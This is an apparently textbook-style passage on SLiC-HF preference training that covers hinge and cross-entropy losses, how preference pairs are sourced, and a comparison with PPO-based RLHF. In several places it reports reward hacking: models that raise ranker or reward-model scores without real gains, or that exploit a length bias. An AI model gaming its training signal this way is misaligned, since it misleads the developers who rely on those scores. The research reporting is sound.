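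Once a pair meets the margin, its hinge term stops contributing to the gradient. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimates how much each training pair affects the model's performance on held-out pairs, and for a hinge loss this estimate is exactly zero for every pair that has met its margin. As training proceeds, the updates come from fewer pairs, though a pair can start contributing again if updates on other examples push its lead back below δ. With DPO's logistic loss, a pair's contribution shrinks gradually and never reaches exactly zero.

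The two likelihoods have equal weights but can move by different amounts. A model computes a raw score for every token before converting the scores to probabilities. Raising a token's score by a small amount raises its log-probability by (1 − p) times that amount, where p is the token's current probability. The factor is 0.1 for a token at 0.9 and 0.99 for a token at 0.01, so raising or lowering the score has a larger effect on the log-probability of an improbable token. The log-likelihood of the preferred answer also cannot rise above zero, while that of the rejected answer can fall without limit, so it is often easier to gain the required lead by lowering the rejected answer. If both answers begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel, and the hinge term acts only from the first difference onward.

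### What the hinge term leaves free

The hinge loss depends only on the difference between the two log-likelihoods. In the example above, the preferred answer's log-likelihood could also have fallen from −42 to −45 and the other's from −40 to −46.5. The preferred answer would then lead by 1.5 and the hinge loss would be zero, but it would be only a twentieth as probable as before. The lost probability would go to other texts, which might be better or worse than either answer.

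Nothing in the loss aims at this outcome, but ordinary gradient steps can produce it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the conditions. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods and η the learning rate. To a first approximation, one hinge update on a pair changes the log-likelihoods by

Δ log P(y⁺ | x) ≈ η(‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

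Δ log P(y⁻ | x) ≈ η(g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

The lead changes by η‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. But g⁺·g⁻ tends to be large when the two answers share many words, because an update that makes one less probable then does the same to the other. Suppose ‖g⁺‖² = 4, ‖g⁻‖² = 9 and g⁺·g⁻ = 5. In units of η, the log-probability of the preferred answer changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and that of the rejected answer by 5 − 9 = −4. The lead grows by 3 even though both answers become less probable. If the sizes of the two gradients were swapped, both answers would become more probable.

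The hinge term also doesn't normalize for length. Suppose one summary has 24 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0 per token, and another has 37 tokens with an average of −0.8. Their totals are −24 and −29.6, so the shorter summary is ahead by 5.6 even though the longer one has the higher average. If the rater preferred the longer summary, the hinge loss with a margin of 1 is 6.6. To meet the margin by raising only the longer summary's log-probability, training would have to increase its average to about −0.62.

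Dumoulin and colleagues show how strong this effect can be. They trained a small model only on news sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, then simulated a rater who chose between two sentences with odds proportional to their likelihoods under the model. The rater preferred a sentence of at most 20 tokens to one of at least 30 in 97% of comparisons, although the model would hardly ever write such short sentences. When they used per-token likelihoods instead, the figure fell to 5%.

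Meng and colleagues argue that when the preferred answer is the longer one, training on summed log-likelihoods has to inflate the probability of long text to offset its lower sum, which raises the risk of poor output. In the SLiC-HF experiments, summaries grew from about 24 words after SFT to about 38, but this is weak evidence for the argument because raters may have liked the fuller summaries. One reason to keep the sum is that it is the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce the answer in plain sampling. Dividing by length can change the ranking, so that an answer the model is less likely to write gets the better average.

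### The cross-entropy term

The second term of the loss, −λ log P(y_ref | x), falls as the target text y_ref becomes more probable, so the model cannot lower all its likelihoods together without raising this term. The term also still affects training on pairs that already meet the margin.

How well the regularization term keeps the preferred answer's likelihood from falling depends on the target text. Later papers, including those of Meng and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues, usually write the SLiC-HF loss with y⁺ itself as the target. In the numerical example, this multiplies g⁺ by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.5, the preferred answer changes by 6 − 5 = +1 and the rejected one by 7.5 − 9 = −1.5, so they now move in opposite directions. Yuan and colleagues saw the preferred likelihood rise when they trained with this version. If the target is a different text, the preferred answer gains only to the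 extent that the two texts have similar gradients.

The original paper considers two targets. One is the reference answer from the SFT data, which here is the summary that the Reddit poster wrote. The other is the best of several summaries generated by the SFT model, as chosen by a reward model or a ranking model, which requires no human-written reference. The table gives the results for a 770-million-parameter model when the ranking model chose the best summaries and ordered the pairs. The win rate is the share of summaries that the ranking model preferred to the human-written reference.

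| Training | Target of the cross-entropy term | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | reference | 44.96% | 23.6 |
| Further SFT, no hinge | best-ranked output | 65.43% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF | reference | 86.21% | 38.0 |
| SLiC-HF | best-ranked output | 85.51% | 37.5 |

The choice of target hardly matters. When a reward model replaced the ranking model, the order of the two targets reversed, with references at 82.42% and best-ranked outputs at 83.52%. The second and fourth rows are more informative because they share a target and differ in the hinge term, which adds 20 percentage points. The size of this gain is less certain than it looks, since the evaluation used the same ranking model that ordered the training pairs, and the summaries also became longer.

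Zhao and colleagues compare the cross-entropy term to the KL penalty in RLHF, which also keeps the model near its starting point. The penalty is the average of log [P(y | x) ÷ P_SFT(y | x)] over answers that the model writes during training. Computing it requires scoring every new answer with the SFT model, so a frozen copy usually stays in memory. For a model with 11 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the copy takes 22 gigabytes. Computing the cross-entropy term requires only the target text and the current model's probabilities. The SFT model still influences this term through the starting weights and the targets, which are either texts it was trained on or answers it wrote.

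This saving comes with a looser constraint. When the targets are best-ranked outputs, the cross-entropy term trains the model on preferences as much as it restrains it, because it keeps raising the targets' likelihood. The KL penalty applies to whatever the model currently writes, so it increases directly if an odd phrase becomes common in the output. The cross-entropy term increases only if that change takes probability away from the targets. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) draws a similar contrast with losses that build the reference model into the score of each answer, where a scaling factor β serves the same purpose as λ.

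A loss of this kind does not protect the rejected answer in the same way. In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) combine a hinge on summed log-likelihoods with a cross-entropy term on the preferred answer, much as SLiC-HF does, but they add a penalty on very low token probabilities in the rejected answer. They reason that rejected answers are often fluent and partly correct, so lowering the probability of all their tokens can damage the model's grammar or reasoning. The hinge reduces this risk because it stops lowering these probabilities once the margin is met, but it does not set a lower limit on them.

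### One training step

The pairs and targets are ready before training starts, so a step consists of scoring texts and updating the weights:

```
for each batch of 32 examples (x, y_pos, y_neg, y_ref):
    lp_pos = sum of log-probabilities of the tokens in y_pos, given x
    lp_neg = sum of log-probabilities of the tokens in y_neg, given x
    lp_ref = sum of log-probabilities of the tokens in y_ref, given x

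    hinge = max(0, 1.0 - lp_pos + lp_neg)
    loss  = average over the batch of (hinge - lambda * lp_ref)

    update the weights along the negative gradient of loss,
        with learning rate 0.00001
```

If the target is the preferred answer, the third sum is unnecessary. The target also doesn't have to belong to the same prompt as the pair. Dumoulin and colleagues write the second term as a separate average over SFT examples.

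The published settings differ from those of the final SLiC experiments in 2022:

| Setting | SLiC | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 10 | 1.0 |
| Learning rate | tuned for each dataset | 10⁻⁵ |
| Batch size | 64 | 32 |
| Regularizer | KL divergence | cross-entropy |
| λ | learning rate × λ = 10⁻⁵ | not stated |

Zhao and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for SLiC-HF, a hundredth of the 10⁻³ they used for SFT. They don't report λ, which hinders exact replication. If they kept the 2022 rule, λ would be 1, but they don't say whether they did.

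Anyone who reproduces the method with current software should also check which loss the software computes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, presents the following formula as the SLiC-HF loss:

max(0, δ − β log [P(y⁺ | x) ÷ P_ref(y⁺ | x)] + β log [P(y⁻ | x) ÷ P_ref(y⁻ | x)])

Here P_ref is the likelihood under a frozen reference model. The accompanying code loads such a model and selects the "hinge" option in TRL, an open-source training library. This version has no cross-entropy term, and it compares the preferred answer's lead with its lead under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the two answers in the first example their original log-likelihoods of −42 and −40, with β = 0.1 and δ = 1. After the updates to −40.5 and −41.8, the original hinge loss is zero, but this one is still 0.67 and reaches zero only when the preferred answer leads by 8.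 If the reference model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the original hinge loss starts at zero, while this version starts at 1 and pushes the two answers further apart.

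## Where the preference pairs come from

The SLiC-HF loss is the same regardless of how the two answers in a pair were written and compared, but the results differ a great deal. Zhao and colleagues tried two sources of pairs, both built on 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had collected in 2020. SLiC-HF-direct trains on these pairs as they are. SLiC-HF-sample-rank uses the comparisons to train a ranking model, samples new summaries from the SFT model, and uses the ranking model to determine which are better.

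### Training directly on the human pairs

The direct recipe needs no ranking model and no new summaries, so it takes about as much engineering as ordinary fine-tuning. Its weakness is that other models wrote the summaries in the pairs. In reinforcement learning, such data are called off-policy because they don't come from the "policy", the model being trained.

Suppose two such summaries have log-likelihoods of −80 and −95 under the model being trained, while the summaries it generates typically have about −30. If the rater preferred the less likely one, the hinge loss pushes the two likelihoods toward the rater's order, but the model would almost never write either summary. Training on this pair can affect the summaries it does write only through generalization.

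In the experiment, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer without converging on a stable length, whereas training with sample-rank converged reliably. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar summaries caused the difference. The human pairs may also have favoured longer summaries. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT model on the preferred summaries from these pairs, its average output grew from 24 to 31 words, compared with 28 when they used the best of its own summaries.

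The direct recipe still reached a win rate of 82.92% against the human-written references, not far below the 86.21% of the best sample-rank version. But Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to pick a checkpoint at which length had grown only moderately, so this result depends on a component that the direct recipe is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Ranking the model's own summaries

In sample-rank, the SFT model writes 8 summaries of each post in its training set. It samples at a temperature of 0.7, which favours probable tokens more than the normal setting of 1 does, and with a top-k of 40, which limits each choice to the 40 most probable tokens. Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of judge, both T5 models with 11 billion parameters that read a text and reply with one word:

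| Judge | Input | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | "Context", the post, "Summary", one summary | "Good" if the rater preferred this summary, otherwise "Bad" |
| Ranking model | "Context", the post, "Summary A", one summary, "Summary B", the other | "A" or "B", whichever the rater preferred |

The reward model scores a summary by the probability it assigns to the word "Good". Its training labels are rather crude, since a decent summary counts as "Bad" if the other in its pair was excellent. The ranking model avoids this problem because it always compares both summaries, as the raters did. On held-out human comparisons, the ranking model's choice matched the rater's 73.23% of the time, and the reward model's matched 71.34% of the time. Smaller T5 versions of these models didn't train reliably.

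Zhao and colleagues create the training pairs through a knockout tournament. The ranking model compares eight summaries in four pairs, then the four winners in two pairs, then the last two summaries with each other. This takes 7 calls to the ranking model and yields 7 training pairs, while comparing every summary with every other would take 28 calls.

The overall winner appears in three pairs, always as the preferred summary, and the four first-round losers appear once each, always as the rejected one. Even a perfect judge would eliminate the second-best summary in the first round one time in seven, when it is drawn against the best. That summary's only pair then trains the model to make it less probable. Enlarging the tournament from 8 to 64 summaries per post raised the win rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

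Sample-rank produces seven pairs for each of the 117,000 posts in the training set, or about 820,000 in total. That is more than twelve times the number of human comparisons. These pairs also include the ranking model's mistakes, and its choice differed from the rater's on more than a quarter of the held-out comparisons.

### Rejection sampling

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, distinguish two mismatches between the pairs and the model in training. First, the answers may come from a different model. Second, the model changes as it trains, so even its own earlier answers gradually become untypical of it. The direct recipe has both mismatches. Sample-rank removes only the first, because all its summaries come from the SFT model.

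Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, try to anticipate the change. Their method, RSO, builds pairs from answers that the model should be writing by the end of training. It defines this target as

P_target(y | x) = P_SFT(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

where r is the reward of an answer, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula starts from what the SFT model would write and shifts probability toward answers with a high reward. It is also the exact solution to the usual RLHF objective, which maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence from the SFT model.

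Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, since Z(x) is a sum over all possible texts. Rejection sampling gets around the problem. One draws answers from the SFT model and keeps each with a probability proportional to P_target ÷ P_SFT, scaled so that the best answer is always kept. That ratio is exp(r ÷ β) ÷ Z(x), and its largest value is exp(r_max ÷ β) ÷ Z(x), where r_max is the highest reward. Dividing one by the other cancels Z(x) and gives the acceptance probability

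exp((r − r_max) ÷ β)

The rewards come from a ranking model like that of SLiC-HF. It compares each answer with a baseline answer drawn at random from the SFT model. If it gives the answer a probability p of being the better one, the reward is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Here are four invented answers:

| Probability of beating the baseline | Reward | Acceptance with β = 0.5 | Acceptance with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
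| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.012 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | 0.002 | 0.54 |

With a small β, RSO relies heavily on the ranking model. As β approaches zero, it keeps only the answers with the highest rewards, which many language model papers call "rejection sampling". With a very large β, it accepts every answer, which is equivalent to sampling from the SFT model. Liu and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 worked best.

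The sampling procedure draws 64 answers to each prompt and keeps 8. In each round, it removes the answers it accepts from the pool and recalculates r_max, the highest reward among those that remain. In the example, removing the top answer leaves the next one with the highest reward, so its acceptance probability rises from 0.20 to 1. The 8 accepted answers form four pairs, which the ranking model labels.

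Liu and colleagues prove that the procedure samples from the target distribution as the number of candidates goes to infinity. With 64 candidates, the procedure only approximates this distribution, and the pool will probably not include a good answer that the SFT model hardly ever writes.

### Nine combinations of loss and source

Liu and colleagues tested three sources of pairs with each of three losses to separate the effect of the pairs from that of the loss. The losses are SLiC-HF's plain hinge, a hinge measured against the reference model, and DPO's logistic loss, which also uses the reference model. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on the Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on AnthropicHH, a set of dialogues with an AI assistant. The table gives win rates in percent against the example answers in the SFT data, according to three judges. "Ranker" is the ranking model that labelled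 the pairs, "gold" is a separate reward model trained on the same human data, and "PaLM" is Google's PaLM 2-L, prompted with a few worked examples.

| Loss | Pairs | TL;DR ranker | TL;DR gold | TL;DR PaLM | HH ranker | HH gold | HH PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | direct | 84.35 | 76.09 | 67.72 | 51.63 | 36.13 | 24.01 |
| Logistic (DPO) | sample-rank | 88.63 | 78.14 | 69.02 | 85.09 | 58.65 | 39.56 |
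| Logistic (DPO) | RSO | 92.37 | 82.22 | 71.86 | 86.94 | 59.15 | 40.98 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | direct | 86.92 | 79.76 | 60.54 | 35.95 | 27.56 | 15.69 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | sample-rank | 90.15 | 80.19 | 67.34 | 80.82 | 54.55 | 30.66 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | RSO | 93.36 | 84.40 | 69.26 | 82.21 | 55.22 | 32.56 |
| Hinge with reference | direct | 83.93 | 76.43 | 66.63 | 49.55 | 37.23 | 22.89 |
| Hinge with reference | sample-rank | 88.04 | 76.57 | 68.46 | 82.40 | 56.55 | 35.96 |
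| Hinge with reference | RSO | 92.80 | 83.45 | 70.84 | 84.44 | 57.75 | 38.58 |

For every loss and every judge, sample-rank beats direct and RSO beats sample-rank. With PaLM as the judge, the score for the plain hinge loss rises from 60.54% with direct pairs to 67.34% with sample-rank on the summaries, and from 15.69% to 30.66% on the dialogues. Most of the gain comes from switching to the model's own answers, and RSO usually adds only one to three points. On the dialogues, direct training with the plain hinge loss does worse than RAFT (24.99%), a baseline that fine-tunes on the best sampled answer without using rejected ones.

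The plain hinge also shows a sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its scores without getting better. On the summaries, it has the highest ranker and gold scores for each source of pairs, but the lowest PaLM scores. The gold model apparently does little to reveal the problem, perhaps because it was trained on the same human data as the ranker. The pattern is limited to the summaries, since the plain hinge scores lowest on the dialogues with nearly every judge.

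These runs differ somewhat from SLiC-HF as published. Liu and colleagues dropped the cross-entropy term after finding that varying its weight from 0 to 500 changed the PaLM score by at most half a point. They also used a single round of comparisons instead of a tournament. Their scaling factor of 0.05 is equivalent to a margin of 20, where Zhao and colleagues used 1, so the plain hinge kept pushing pairs apart for much longer. This may have contributed to the reward hacking. Liu and colleagues chose 0.05 because it gave a higher win rate on the summaries than 0.005 or 0.5 (margins of 200 and 2).

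Human raters agreed with the automatic judges that RSO was best, but on summaries they preferred direct to sample-rank, while the judges preferred sample-rank. The raters saw three answers at a time, one from each source of pairs. With the logistic loss, they chose the RSO summary as the best 48% of the time, the direct one 21% and the sample-rank one 10%. On a five-point quality scale, the direct summaries scored slightly higher than the sample-rank ones, at 3.84 against 3.74. The hinge with a reference model gave the same order. The evidence that sample-rank is better than direct training on summaries therefore comes mostly from automatic judges. For the dialogues, raters put sample-rank ahead of direct, as the judges had. The human evaluation did not include the plain hinge.

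A further test with the logistic loss on the summaries compares ways of choosing and pairing candidates:

| Candidates | Pairing | Ranker win rate (%) | PaLM win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from the SFT model | first round only | 88.63 | 68.51 |
| 8 from the SFT model | full tournament | 90.69 | 68.57 |
| 8 chosen by RSO | first round only | 92.37 | 71.86 |
| 8 chosen by RSO | full tournament | 93.35 | 71.69 |
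| 64 from the SFT model | first round only | 88.91 | 68.84 |
| 64 from the SFT model | full tournament | 91.14 | 71.08 |

The tournament always raises the score given by the ranking model used to run it, but PaLM's ratings show a clear benefit only with 64 candidates. That version comes close to RSO, though it needs 63 training pairs per prompt compared with RSO's 4. Before training, RSO calls the ranking model about 67 times per prompt, compared with 7 for SLiC-HF. Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time.

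The source of the pairs mattered less for a larger model on summarization, the easier task. With an 11-billion-parameter T5 and the logistic loss, the three sources scored between 85.03% and 86.01% with PaLM on the summaries, but they still ranged from 52.80% for direct to 70.26% for RSO on the dialogues.

### Labelling fresh answers during training

The gradual mismatch between the labelled answers and the model's current ones disappears if the model generates new answers throughout training and a judge labels them immediately. People are too slow and expensive for this. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 training steps, or 256,000 samples, to see a change in behaviour, so they used a large language model as the judge. At each step, the current model generates two answers to a prompt, and PaLM 2-L compares them in both orders to cancel out any position bias. The two answers and the resulting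 preference form a training pair. Zhao and colleagues had already pointed out that SLiC-HF can use AI labels in exactly the same way as human ones.

Guo and colleagues tested this with three losses on the Reddit summaries, and human raters compared each online version with its offline counterpart, which used the stored human pairs:

| Loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Quality, online and offline |
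|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% | 3.85 and 3.23 |
| IPO | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% | 3.84 and 2.93 |
| DPO | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 and 3.46 |

IPO is a relative of DPO that uses a squared-error loss. The SLiC loss in this test is a hinge with a reference model and a scaling factor of 0.002. It reaches zero only when the preferred answer's log-probability lead is at least 500 greater than under the reference model, which practically never happens with short summaries. The test therefore provides little evidence about the plain hinge with its small margin.

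The comparison also changes two things, since the online versions used fresh answers and replaced human labels with a model's. The result depended heavily on which model supplied the labels. In comparisons scored by Gemini Pro, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time with labels from PaLM 2-L, but only 47% with the smaller PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, the same size as the model being trained. Fresh answers labeled by a weaker model were somewhat worse than old answers with human labels. The online models also wrote longer answers, although DPO's advantage remained when raters' scores were compared at equal length.

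Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, avoid the problem of unequal judges by training their online judge, a preference model, on the same human pairs that the offline version uses directly. On four datasets, online training generally gave better answers at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and its best results were also better. Neither the wider variety of online answers nor the quality of the stored ones convincingly explained the gap. Offline training did improve when the stored answers came from a model close to the starting one, which supports the idea behind sample-rank.

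Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the gradual mismatch in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and varied how often the model that writes the answers received the latest weights. In the offline version it never did, so all answers came from the starting model, as in sample-rank. A reward model labelled the answers to general requests, and a program checked the answers to mathematics problems.

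| Model that writes the answers | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Starting model throughout | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Current model at every step | 58.7 | 62.8 |

AlpacaEval tests models on general requests, here with GPT-4o as the judge and a correction for length. The correction matters because the online models learned to exploit the reward model's bias toward long answers. Answers from the starting model gave only part of the available gain, especially on general requests. Updating the copy every 10 steps recovered nearly all of the rest, and the answers for those 10 steps can be generated in parallel.

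Fresh pairs are not always better, however. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, ran two rounds of training with the SLiC-HF loss and chose the source of the pairs separately for each round. "Stored" answers come from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers from many models, and "fresh" ones from the model itself at the start of the round. The same preference model labelled both kinds. The figures are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in percent:

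| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| stored | – | 28.88 | 17.73 | 5.97 |
| fresh | – | 31.06 | 15.26 | 5.32 |
| stored | stored | 28.18 | 21.59 | 8.55 |
| stored | fresh | 12.66 | 25.32 | 7.77 |
| fresh | stored | 32.63 | 19.84 | 6.38 |
| fresh | fresh | 39.46 | 19.93 | 6.01 |

Llama 3, the strongest of the three models at the start, did best with fresh pairs in both rounds. Zephyr did best with stored pairs followed by fresh ones, and Phi-2 with stored pairs throughout. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that if a weak model's answers are all poor, comparing them teaches it little about good ones, so it first needs varied examples from elsewhere. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly says that online methods in general can learn only from what the model produces.

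Sun and colleagues propose choosing the source by having the preference model compare fresh and stored answers to the same prompts, then training on whichever kind wins more often. This test predicted the better source in most of their experiments, but it failed for Llama 3. After a round of training on stored pairs, fresh answers won the comparison, yet training on them lowered the win rate from 28.88% to 12.66%. With DPO, the same sequence raised the win rate to 40.57%. They suggest that the difference between the two losses may be responsible, but they don't identify the cause.

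*CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, found that a model gained less from another model's answers than from its own. EuroLLM-9B, trained with DPO on answers from aya-3B, gained at most 1.7 points over the baseline and often nothing, whereas training on its own answers improved it in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the gap to which model wrote the answers, not to their quality.

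Many developers use a compromise between stored and fully online pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a common one, in which the model writes a batch of answers before training starts or resumes, and developers mix the resulting pairs with stored ones. Plain sample-rank is also still used. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies it to agents that carry out research tasks, which are expensive to run during training. The fine-tuned agent attempts each task several times, and each of the two best attempts is paired with each of the two worst. Unlike a tournament, this method never uses middling attempts. It produced about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

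## SLiC-HF compared with reinforcement learning on a reward model

In SLiC-HF, a ranking model trained on human comparisons can label pairs of summaries before the language model trains on them. In RLHF, a reward model trained on the same kind of data scores new summaries throughout the language model's training, and the language model learns to write summaries that score higher. Zhao and colleagues proposed SLiC-HF as an alternative to RLHF that needs less computation, and compared it with OpenAI's 2020 summarization system, which used proximal policy optimization (PPO).

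### RLHF with PPO, step by step

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built that system from GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. To make a reward model, they took a copy of the fine-tuned model and added a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. The loss for a preference pair is

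−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that people prefer y⁺. If the preferred summary scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on this difference, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

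The reward model then stays fixed while the language model trains in a loop:

1. The language model writes a summary of each post in a batch.
2. The reward model scores every finished summary, and the software subtracts a penalty if the summary is much more probable than it was under the SFT model.
3. A value network estimates, at each token, what the final score will be.
4. PPO uses the scores and estimates to update the language model and the value network, going over the batch four times.
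5. The updated language model writes the next batch.

For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a batch held 256 summaries and training used a million, so the loop ran about 3,900 times.

The penalty in step 2 makes the full reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [P(y | x) ÷ P_SFT(y | x)]

where β was 0.05. Suppose a summary scores 2.0 and its log-likelihood has risen from −35 under the SFT model to −25. The penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which leaves a reward of 1.5. This KL penalty discourages the model from writing the same kind of summary every time, and keeps its output close to the text on which the reward model learned to judge.

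The second purpose matters because a reward model becomes unreliable when a model is optimized against it too heavily. Stiennon and colleagues trained several models against an early reward model, using penalties of different strengths. Light optimization produced summaries that people liked better than those from before the optimization. With more optimization, people's ratings fell even though the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

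The reward model scores only complete summaries, so a good score doesn't show which of the forty or so tokens contributed to it. The value network helps by predicting the final score from the summary so far. If it predicts 0.8 before a token and 1.1 after it, that token gets credit for the difference of 0.3, which is called its advantage. (PPO usually blends this figure with the estimates at later tokens.) Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own parameters because sharing them with the language model led to clearly lower rewards, and they initialized it from the reward model. The separate value network adds another full-sized model to the training loop.

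PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, but it limits the size of each change. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the summary, and A its advantage. For each token, PPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip keeps ρ within the given range. With ε at a typical value of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gains nothing further once it is 1.2 times as probable as before. Without this limit, four passes over the same batch could move the model too far on the basis of noisy estimates.

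### SLiC-HF still learns from a trained judge

Of SLiC-HF's two recipes, only SLiC-HF-direct learns from human preferences without a reward model, though the method as a whole is often described this way. For example, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) introduces SLiC-HF as an offline objective that directly reuses human preference data, and only then describes the two recipes. The sample-rank recipe, which gave the best results in the original paper, first trains a ranking or reward model on the human comparisons. In those experiments, this model had 11 billion parameters, 14 times as many as the language model that learned from its labels.

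Sample-rank uses the ranking model to label a fixed set of summaries once, instead of running reinforcement learning on its scores. The hinge loss uses only which summary the ranking model preferred in each pair. In RLHF, the language model can happen to write an odd phrase that the reward model overrates, get a high reward for it and use it more often. SLiC-HF doesn't have this feedback loop because nothing scores the text that the language model writes during training. However, the training pairs still contain the ranking model's mistakes on the original summaries, and Liu and colleagues saw signs of reward hacking with a similar method.

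Methods are usually classified as online or offline by when their training examples are produced. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls a method online if the model learns from new examples it collects during training, and offline if it learns from data collected beforehand. By this definition, both SLiC-HF recipes, with and without a ranking model, are offline.

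Zhao and colleagues suggest that their method might also learn from a less noisy signal, partly because reinforcement learning needs a score for each summary, whereas raters only compare summaries. Converting comparisons into scores may lose information. They estimate this loss by checking how accurately their ranking model and reward model predict human comparisons, and the ranking model was about two percentage points more accurate. But the estimate may not apply to the reward model in the OpenAI system, which learned from score differences within pairs, whereas theirs learned from separate "Good" and "Bad" labels.

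Reinforcement learning also needs a value network to predict the quality of a summary from its first few words, which is hard even for people. The SLiC-HF paper conjectures, without testing it, that errors in these predictions make reinforcement learning less stable. SLiC-HF avoids the problem by not assigning credit to individual tokens. If a rater rejects a summary because of one wrong name, the hinge loss pushes down the log-probability of every token in it, except where the term for the preferred summary pushes it up.

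### Memory and computing time

Zhao and colleagues compare the costs as follows, with p standing for the number of parameters in the language model:

| | RLHF with PPO | SLiC-HF sample-rank | SLiC-HF direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional models | reward, value, SFT | ranking | none |
| Parameters in memory during training | 4p | p | p |
| Parameters updated per step | 2p | p | p |
| Summaries generated | 1 million | 800,000 | none |
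| When generation happens | during training | before training | – |
| Summaries that can be generated in parallel | one batch | the whole training set | – |

The OpenAI system stored its weights at four bytes each during reinforcement learning, so four models with 6.7 billion parameters each take about 107 gigabytes, compared with 27 for one. The ratio of total training memory is smaller than four because training also needs memory for gradients and the optimizer. Each trained parameter requires three more numbers, which are its gradient and two values kept by Adam, the optimizer that OpenAI used. If each model has p parameters, PPO stores 4p + 6p = 10p numbers because it trains both the language model and the value network. SLiC-HF with the same optimizer trains only the language model and stores p + 3p = 4p. PPO therefore needs 2.5 times as much memory, before counting the memory for intermediate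 results.

The table also omits the memory needed to train the ranking or reward model. In the main SLiC-HF experiments, the ranking model had 11 billion parameters, far more than the language model, and training it takes more memory than running PPO on four models of 770 million parameters. But RLHF also has to train a reward model, and must keep it available while the language model trains. SLiC-HF can remove the ranking model from memory once it has labelled the pairs, which makes it easier to combine a small language model with a large ranking model.

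SLiC-HF and PPO generate roughly equal numbers of summaries, according to Zhao and colleagues. SLiC-HF generates eight for each of 117,000 posts, or about 940,000 in total. Its main advantage is that it reduces waiting time. PPO has to update the model on each batch of summaries before generating the next, whereas SLiC-HF generates all its summaries from the unchanged SFT model, so any number of machines can work at once. The software can also process each post once and reuse the result for all eight summaries, which helps because posts are much longer than summaries.

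How much time this saves is uncertain, since Zhao and colleagues don't report training times for either method. They say that a SLiC-HF step takes about as long as a fine-tuning step. They also give PPO's batch size as 512, but that was the setting for OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model. The larger model they compared their results with used 256, so its training had to wait twice as often. Stiennon and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for that model took about 320 GPU-days.

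The figure of 4p is specific to PPO. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the PPO pipeline as four models that must run in sync, but many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which usually has no value network. As *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains, GRPO instead has the model write several answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the first answer has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25.

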